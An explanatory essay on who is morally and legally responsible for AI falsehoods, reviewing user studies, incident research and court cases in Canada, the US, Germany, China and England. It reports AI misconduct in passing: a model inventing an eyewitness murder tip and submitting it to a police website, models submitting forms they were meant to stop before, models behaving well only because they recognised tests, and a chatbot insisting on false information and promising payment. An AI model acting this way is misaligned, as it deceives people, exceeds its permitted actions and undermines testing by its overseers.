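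Who can best prevent an unintentional error depends on the facts it concerns. The doctor heard the patient mention penicillin and could correct the note in seconds, while the developer could not have known about the allergy. Invented references are different because a program can look them up. If 10,000 users each spend two minutes a day looking up references, together they spend more than 330 hours a day on work that the deployer could largely automate. The deployer therefore has a stronger reason to act, though users still have a duty to check.

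**Indifference produced by training.** A customer can't see that training has made a shop's chatbot say whatever pleases people, and the shop may not know either. The developer chose the reward and can compare the model's claims before and after training, as Liang and colleagues did with their simulated shop. A developer who finds the effect but keeps the reward because customers like the answers knowingly accepts false claims.

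Not knowing about the effect should excuse a developer only if the developer made a reasonable effort to look for it. Otherwise, the companies that tested least would have the best defence. People can reasonably disagree about how much effort is enough, particularly for effects that nobody had described when the developer trained the model.

**Lies by the AI system.** When an employee lies on their own initiative, we blame the employee and may partly excuse the employer. If an AI system can't deserve blame, it is less clear that its choice to lie excuses anyone. One view is that the blame goes back to the people who built and ran the system, and another is that it disappears because none of them chose the lie. The gap in responsibility looks widest for this kind of error, because the system does something that would be blameworthy in a person but may not be able to deserve blame.

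Facts about the case can narrow the disagreement. A developer that had seen similar lies in tests had some warning, and so did a deployer that had told the chatbot to sell as much as possible. Either has a better excuse if it tested carefully and the system behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

**Falsehoods ordered by a person.** A seller who knows about failed trials and asks a chatbot to invent successful ones is responsible for the lie, because the seller has both knowledge and control. Using a machine to write it is no more of an excuse than using a typist. People disagree about how much responsibility the developer shares. Refusing a request for "15 headlines that will fool voters" does little harm, but a request for a realistic news report may come from a novelist. The developer can't fairly be blamed for every disguised request, but it has a duty to act once it sees a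 pattern.

### How people assign blame

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how ordinary users see responsibility. Its 162 participants saw conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, invented a reference or made a sexist suggestion about careers, and then apologised. They also rated how much control and responsibility chatbots have over their own actions and the consequences, giving an average of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants explained their ratings, about 39% described chatbots as mere programs, and about 31% pointed to the humans behind them.

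Most participants were therefore unwilling to blame the chatbot. But the question covered both control and responsibility, so a low score might mean only that participants thought chatbots don't control what they do. The study also didn't measure how people would divide the blame between developer, deployer and user.

Participants were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it invented a reference than after it gave a wrong booking time, although neither error was intentional. One participant said that making up an entire article was "a major problem", but mixing up a time zone was not. Each kind of error appeared in only one story, so other details of the stories may partly explain the difference in trust.

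Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but showed no clear preference when the error was an invented reference. Some who rejected an explanation thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. Ashktorab and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Smith, who holds that a full apology comes from the responsible party and includes a commitment to reform. A chatbot's "I'm so sorry" doesn't meet this standard, because the chatbot can't commit its developer to anything. Nor does it reduce the company's obligation to make whatever repair it already owed.

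### Tracing incidents to design choices

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to measure the developers' share directly. They used GPT-5 to find workplace incidents in the AI Incident Database and kept 214 that involved tasks they had surveyed workers and developers about. The survey asked which traits an AI system should have for each task, such as being practical or imaginative.

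An incident counted as a mismatch if the AI showed a trait workers didn't want and GPT-5 judged that the incident would not have happened without that trait. By this definition, 179 incidents (84%) were mismatches. Some involved several tasks, so there were 378 mismatched tasks in total. The researchers attribute 293 of these tasks to developers, because the surveyed developers wanted a different trait from the one workers wanted. That is 77.5% of the tasks, although the paper gives 73.6%.

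Neither figure is good evidence of blame. The surveyed developers may not have built any of the systems involved, so their preferences don't show what the actual builders chose. Wanting a legal tool to be imaginative also doesn't mean wanting it to invent court cases. The 84% is less striking than it looks because the most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, and greater precision would have prevented almost any factual error.

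The study's case on Amazon's automated management of its Flex delivery drivers gives a better clue to who is responsible. The system penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic or weather. The study quotes an engineer as saying that people inside Amazon thought the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". If that is accurate, people at the company knew about the harm and accepted it. The researchers also say that developers' choices reflect their employers' priorities, which is a reason to look at the company before blaming its engineers.

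### A framework with named roles

One way to avoid arguing about responsibility after the harm is to assign it beforehand. In August 2026, Chaturvedi and colleagues proposed a framework called LAAF, based on a review of 122 studies, which names who should answer for each of four layers:

| Layer | What it should provide | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its origins | A record of the model's version and training | The model's developer, and anyone who trains it further |
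| Application | Reliable sources, safeguards, and rules for when to decline | The application's developer and the deployer |
| Human review | A person with the authority to overrule the output | The deployer and the professional who reviews |
| Governance and redress | Audits, responses to incidents and a way to put harm right | The deployer |

In the clinic, this would mean recording which model version drafted the note, what the doctor changed and who handles the patient's complaint. The framework also partly addresses the crumple zone, since it requires the deployer to specify what reviewers check, when, with what information and with what authority.

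Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often breaks down between the bottom two layers, the model and the application. A deployer can't order the developer to change the model, so it can only choose another model or rely on its contract and the law. This is especially a problem for indifference produced by training, because the deployer has to answer to its customers for a tendency that only the developer can remove.

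Nobody has tested whether organisations that follow the framework cause less harm, and Chaturvedi and colleagues describe it as a synthesis of earlier work, not a validated tool. They compared it with 14 other frameworks and found that only theirs met all seven of their criteria, but they did the scoring themselves. The framework identifies who must answer for each layer, but not whether that person deserves blame when something goes wrong. It also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but an AI agent may complete an action before anyone sees it.

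### The false police tip

The false police tip discussed earlier is a real example of this. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account.

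Matthias's argument probably doesn't apply here, because the general risk was foreseeable, even though nothing in these reports suggests that anyone at Anthropic chose or foresaw this particular tip. If, for example, one webpage in 500 has a form whose contents could mislead someone, a model that visits 1,000 random pages has about an 86% chance of meeting at least one. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from submitting forms. A technical block would be safer than an instruction, since Anderson also reports that a model submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before submission.

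Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so it seems no one else could share the blame, whether the model was lying, was indifferent to the truth or mistook the website for part of a test. Which explanation is correct could still affect how much blame the company deserves. If earlier tests had shown the model inventing facts to complete forms, for example, Anthropic would have had a clearer warning.

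The company also owed repair to the police and perhaps to the victim's family. The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as stressing that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. If the company didn't know about the tip for most of that time, it wasn't monitoring the model closely enough. If it did know, it should have told the police sooner, because a detective could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

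## How courts and regulators have assigned liability

Courts decide whether the law obliges someone to pay for an error, correct it or stop repeating it, which is a narrower question than who deserves blame. Under *fault-based* liability, the claimant must show that the defendant did something wrong, such as taking too little care (negligence). Under *strict* liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care. An *injunction* is an order to stop doing something, and in some countries a court can grant one without finding fault.

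### A customer given the wrong terms

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the application.

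In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a misleading answer from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. That requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

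Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fare, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees. It didn't need to know why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a language model or a program following an outdated script.

The decision has limited value as a precedent. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully would have a stronger defence against a negligence claim.

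A German clinic's chatbot made a similar error. According to a judgment published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, someone asked it in April 2025 whether the clinic's directors, "Rick and Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes, although the clinic's website had never said so. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* appears to cite the same case, from the Higher Regional Court in Hamm. That court held the clinic responsible under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In both cases the chatbot misstated facts about the company that the company could have checked more easily than anyone else.

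### A person accused of something they did not do

The people an AI system writes about have usually not agreed to anything or seen any warnings. Even so, the developer won the best-known American case.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025) recounts, he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT said it could not open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

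In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

1. **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document, and he had seen general warnings about errors.
2. **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He also counted as a public figure, so he had to show "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
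3. **Loss.** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

The first ground is narrow because it depends on what Riehl knew. He was familiar with the lawsuit, had a copy of the complaint and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. An employer who looked up Walters before hiring him would not have had the same knowledge. The court also cited expert evidence that Riehl's prompting and his decision to ignore the warnings had contributed to the error (Dori, 2025, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*).

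Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it was careless to release a program known to invent things. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however hard it tried to prevent them, which would amount to strict liability. It accepted unchallenged expert testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, objects that the largest company in effect sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it.

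In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck, an activist, alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assaults, criminal convictions and an ex-wife in 22 outputs from August to October 2025. He had sent two letters to Google's legal department before the first of these outputs appeared.

The judge has not found Google liable. At this stage a Delaware court has to accept a claimant's factual allegations if they are conceivable, and the judge accepted even some weak ones. Starbuck relies on output in which Google's AI "admitted" that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had built in a bias against him. But a chatbot that invents convictions could also have invented the number and the bias. The letters could be much better evidence, because if the people responsible for the outputs read them and did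 nothing, Google would find it harder to say that it did not know. Starbuck still has to prove what the letters said and who read them.

### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

In the main German case, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google on 28 May to stop repeating most of the claims its AI Overviews had made about a Munich publisher, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. In January 2026, searches for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam" had produced overviews that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unexpected bills and frequent changes of name. The system had mixed up the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies.

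German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to what it links to. It has to act only when someone reports an obvious violation, because nobody could run a search engine while checking the whole web. Google asked for the same treatment for its AI overviews. The court refused because it considered the overviews Google's own statements. They answered the question in their own words and structure, and contained claims that were in none of the linked pages. The first source cited did not mention the publishers.

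The court also reasoned that if a search engine links to a false article, the victim can take action against the article's author. When the AI invents the accusation, no such author exists, so victims would have little protection if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The kind of error therefore matters here, unlike in Moffatt's case. The court's argument is strong for invented claims but weaker for claims copied faithfully from a false page, because the victim could also sue the page's owner.

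Google also argued that informed users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a self-contained statement can do harm by itself, as a newspaper's front page can. It added that an overview would lose most of its usefulness if readers had to check it against every link.

The publishers did not win on every point. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that neither overview said they sold subscriptions unethically, which was one of the claims they objected to. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would prohibit an inference only if the text made it unavoidable. Someone harmed by a true but misleading statement may therefore have a harder case than someone harmed by a plainly false one.

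The Munich court also had to weigh Google's freedom of expression, and it gave this less weight because an algorithm had produced the text and it didn't express anyone's conviction. In American law, the lack of a human belief tends to help the defendant, as it helped OpenAI in Georgia, because a public figure who sues has to prove what somebody knew.

The two outcomes are still less contradictory than they look:

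| | Walters v. OpenAI | Publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | Money | An order to stop |
| Who read the text | A journalist who soon found it was false | Potentially anyone who ran the search |
| Warning | General notices, and a specific one that the program could not open the document | None in the overview, according to the court |
| Complaint before the lawsuit | None | Letter, email and online form |
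| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | No |

The Munich order is provisional, and the court did not find that Google owed the publishers compensation. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content* reports that Google plans to appeal and says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". The Georgia court did not decide whether OpenAI could keep repeating the accusation.

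Other German courts are divided. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a case in which Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained the day he learned of it, and a lawyer then sent a warning, but Google declined to act. On 24 September 2026, the Regional Court in Aachen ordered Google to stop, relying on the Munich reasoning and on Google's knowledge of the error.

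The Aachen court thought Google could easily have checked the claim by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI. This is generally a poor test, because a sycophantic model may also agree with an unjustified complaint. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable.

A Berlin court ruled for Google on 1 June 2026 in LG Berlin II (2026), a case about AI answers to a request for "scent twins", perfumes that smell like better-known ones. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court saw the answers as summaries of other people's websites, for which Google only provides the technical means. The law firm finds this closer to how AI search works. Both decisions could still be right, because the Berlin claims were about trade marks and unfair competition. The court was therefore deciding whether Google was advertising,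 not whether it had falsely accused anyone.

### A user who got a wrong answer

In 2025, a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot kept replying that the information was correct. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

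The dismissal must have come in December 2025, although Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG places it in January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) cites the court's own notice of 29 December 2025, which says that the judgment had already taken effect.

The court first held that the promise did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person, nobody at the company had decided to make the offer, and the user could not reasonably have relied on it. The court then classified the chatbot as a service and not a product, which ruled out strict product liability under Chinese law. The user therefore had to prove fault, and the court looked at three duties:

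- **Illegal content.** Providers have strict duties to review harmful or prohibited material, but the law does not require every other answer to be accurate.
- **Warnings.** They have to tell users clearly that answers may be wrong, with more specific warnings where safety or property is at stake.
- **Technical measures.** They have to use the methods that are standard in the industry, and more than that for services such as healthcare or psychological counselling.

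The company had met all three, and the court stressed that the user, who had spotted the mistake during the conversation, had suffered no actual harm. The judgment does not settle who is liable when someone misses an application deadline or takes the wrong medicine because of a chatbot.

Hangzhou and *Moffatt* can be reconciled, although in each case a chatbot told a user about money he could claim. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refund policy, and Moffatt reasonably believed the answer and spent money because of it. The Chinese chatbot answered questions on any subject and made an offer that no sensible company would make.

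### Professionals who did not check

A professional who passes on an AI system's error is usually held responsible for it, whatever the developer did. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the other side could not find the cases, the lawyers supplied texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the false opinions.

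The judge saw nothing improper in using AI for help. The lawyers made the case worse by standing by the citations after others had questioned them, which turned the model's error into something close to a deliberate falsehood of their own. The judge remarked that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

The English High Court set out a similar scale of penalties, based on what the lawyer knew, in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). In a second case heard with it, 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The client had found them using AI, and the solicitor had relied on the client's research. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that a lawyer who deliberately puts false material before a court to interfere with justice could be guilty of a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

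Heavier warnings have not ended the problem, and in 2026 the High Court dealt with an invented citation from a Crown prosecutor. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, so it can't include invented citations that nobody noticed.

The law is clearest on AI errors in court filings, because a lawyer vouches for a filing by signing it and can look up a citation in minutes. A general notice that AI makes mistakes is no defence. If anything, it counts against a lawyer who read the notice and still didn't check.

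Consultants answer to their clients under contract. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the last instalment of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The revised version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. The department said the report's recommendations still stood, so a client can recover money for bad work even if the errors did not change the conclusion. The parties settled the matter themselves, so the repayment doesn't show what a court would have ordered.

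### People who use AI to deceive

Deliberate falsehoods require little new law because fraud and false advertising were already illegal. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, covers reviews written by AI as well as by people, so a business that invents customer reviews can't defend itself by saying a program wrote them. The rule imposes financial penalties only for knowing violations.

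Whether the toolmaker is also liable is harder to decide. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Rytr, a writing assistant with a feature that produced detailed customer reviews from very little input. The Commission alleged that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the Commission cancelled the order, reasoning that the possibility of misuse was not enough to make a tool unlawful.

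Both positions have some merit. A program that adds product details its user never supplied does more than a word processor. But a shop owner might also use it to draft a sample review, and the toolmaker can't see which reviews end up on a website. Evidence that the toolmaker knew what particular customers were doing would help settle such a case, much as prior notice did in Aachen.

### What new European legislation covers

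The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It might therefore seem to make developers liable for hallucinations.

The directive would not have helped in most of the cases above. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover damage to reputation or financial loss on its own, so it would not have helped Moffatt. Its preamble also states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files.

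Liability is less clear when false information causes an injury. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The court held that, under the old directive, the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

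A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is like wrong advice printed in a newspaper. The patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, while a medical chatbot exists to produce it, so wrong doses show that the software itself works badly. The patient's argument seems stronger for a product sold to calculate doses than for a general chatbot, but the directive does not settle the question. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so national law governs most of what the directive does not cover.

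The AI Act barely addresses compensation. The Munich court found that the Act lets people complain to a regulator but leaves their ordinary legal claims unchanged. Article 50 of the Act requires disclosure, originally from 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on what it generates. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to meet the marking requirement, so the date for that requirement can depend on when a system was released.

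Deployers do not have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption is a reasonable way to ensure that somebody answers for the text, but it does not ensure that the text is true, because reviewers miss many errors.

### What a warning is worth

Warnings helped the defendants in Georgia and Hangzhou, but Google's appeal to its users' caution failed in Munich. The argument for accepting warnings is that readers who expect mistakes are less likely to believe or act on false information. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers responded by comparing OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who spreads a rumour after admitting that it may be false. Goldman makes the related point that if general disclaimers are enough, no such lawsuit can succeed.

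Courts could reasonably give specific warnings much more weight than general ones. "I can't open this document" gives readers a good reason to disbelieve a summary of that document, while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* describes the notice that now appears in small grey text at the end of Google's overviews, and expresses doubt that it would change the result.

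Even a good warning protects only the person who reads it. It does not help the person accused if an employer half-believes the accusation and quietly picks another candidate.

### Fault or strict liability

Judges often explain negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In the version made famous by the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is careless if

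B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would remove.

Suppose a company's chatbot causes 100 losses a year of $1,000 each, and a $30,000 check would prevent 60 of them. Because the check would prevent $60,000 in losses, a company that skips it is careless under a fault rule. Under strict liability the company would also buy the check, because it costs less than compensating the victims of those 60 losses. No worthwhile precaution would prevent the other 40 losses. The victims bear that $40,000 under a fault rule, whereas the company bears it under strict liability.

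The best argument for strict liability is that the developer holds nearly all the information a court needs to apply the negligence formula, including what precautions were available and how well they would have worked. Walters lost partly because he could not say what a careful developer would have done, and few private individuals could. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer that question, because the company pays for the losses whether or not it was careful. The company can then use its own test results to decide which precautions are worth the money. It also bears the cost of the remaining harm, which would otherwise fall on people who never chose to use the product.

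The best argument for requiring fault is that, without that requirement, a developer would pay for all the harm its answers do but couldn't charge for all the good. A free answer that warns someone off a fraudulent company may save them thousands, and the developer earns almost nothing from it. A developer that must pay for wrong accusations and earns so little from correct ones is safest making none. TCI Law gives the example of a user who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt. A system that avoids saying anything negative about anyone would be useless to that person.

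A third argument, that fault-based rules give companies a reason to improve, is weaker. AEI (2025) defends the Georgia decision partly because it rewards developers for issuing warnings and working to reduce errors. But strict liability also rewards reducing errors, because companies avoid paying damages for the errors they prevent. The clearer difference is that a fault rule can reward a company for issuing a warning even when the warning prevents no harm.

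The stronger argument seems to depend on how easily the defendant could have verified the claim. An airline has a limited number of fares and policies, so it can check its chatbot's answers against all of them. Strict liability would cost it little and would be unlikely to stop it from answering customers' questions. A general chatbot receives questions about everything, so strict liability creates a more serious risk of losing useful answers, and a fault rule for compensation is easier to defend.

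The law can make a company pay compensation only if it was at fault, but still require it to stop repeating a falsehood after a complaint, whether or not it was careless. The company then has to check one claim against its sources rather than search everything its system might say. The German decisions on false accusations point roughly in this direction, although the Munich court left open whether the duty begins only with a complaint.

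Relying on complaints has two weaknesses. Victims first have to find out about the accusation, and the doctor in Aachen learned of his supposed conviction only because a colleague saw it. The system also writes a new answer each time, so blocking one answer may not block the next. After the doctor complained, searches with other terms produced similar accusations. Google said it had acted quickly to correct false claims about a Minnesota solar company, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* found that a search in November 2025 still returned a damaging claim about the company. An effective order therefore has to cover the accusation however the system words it.
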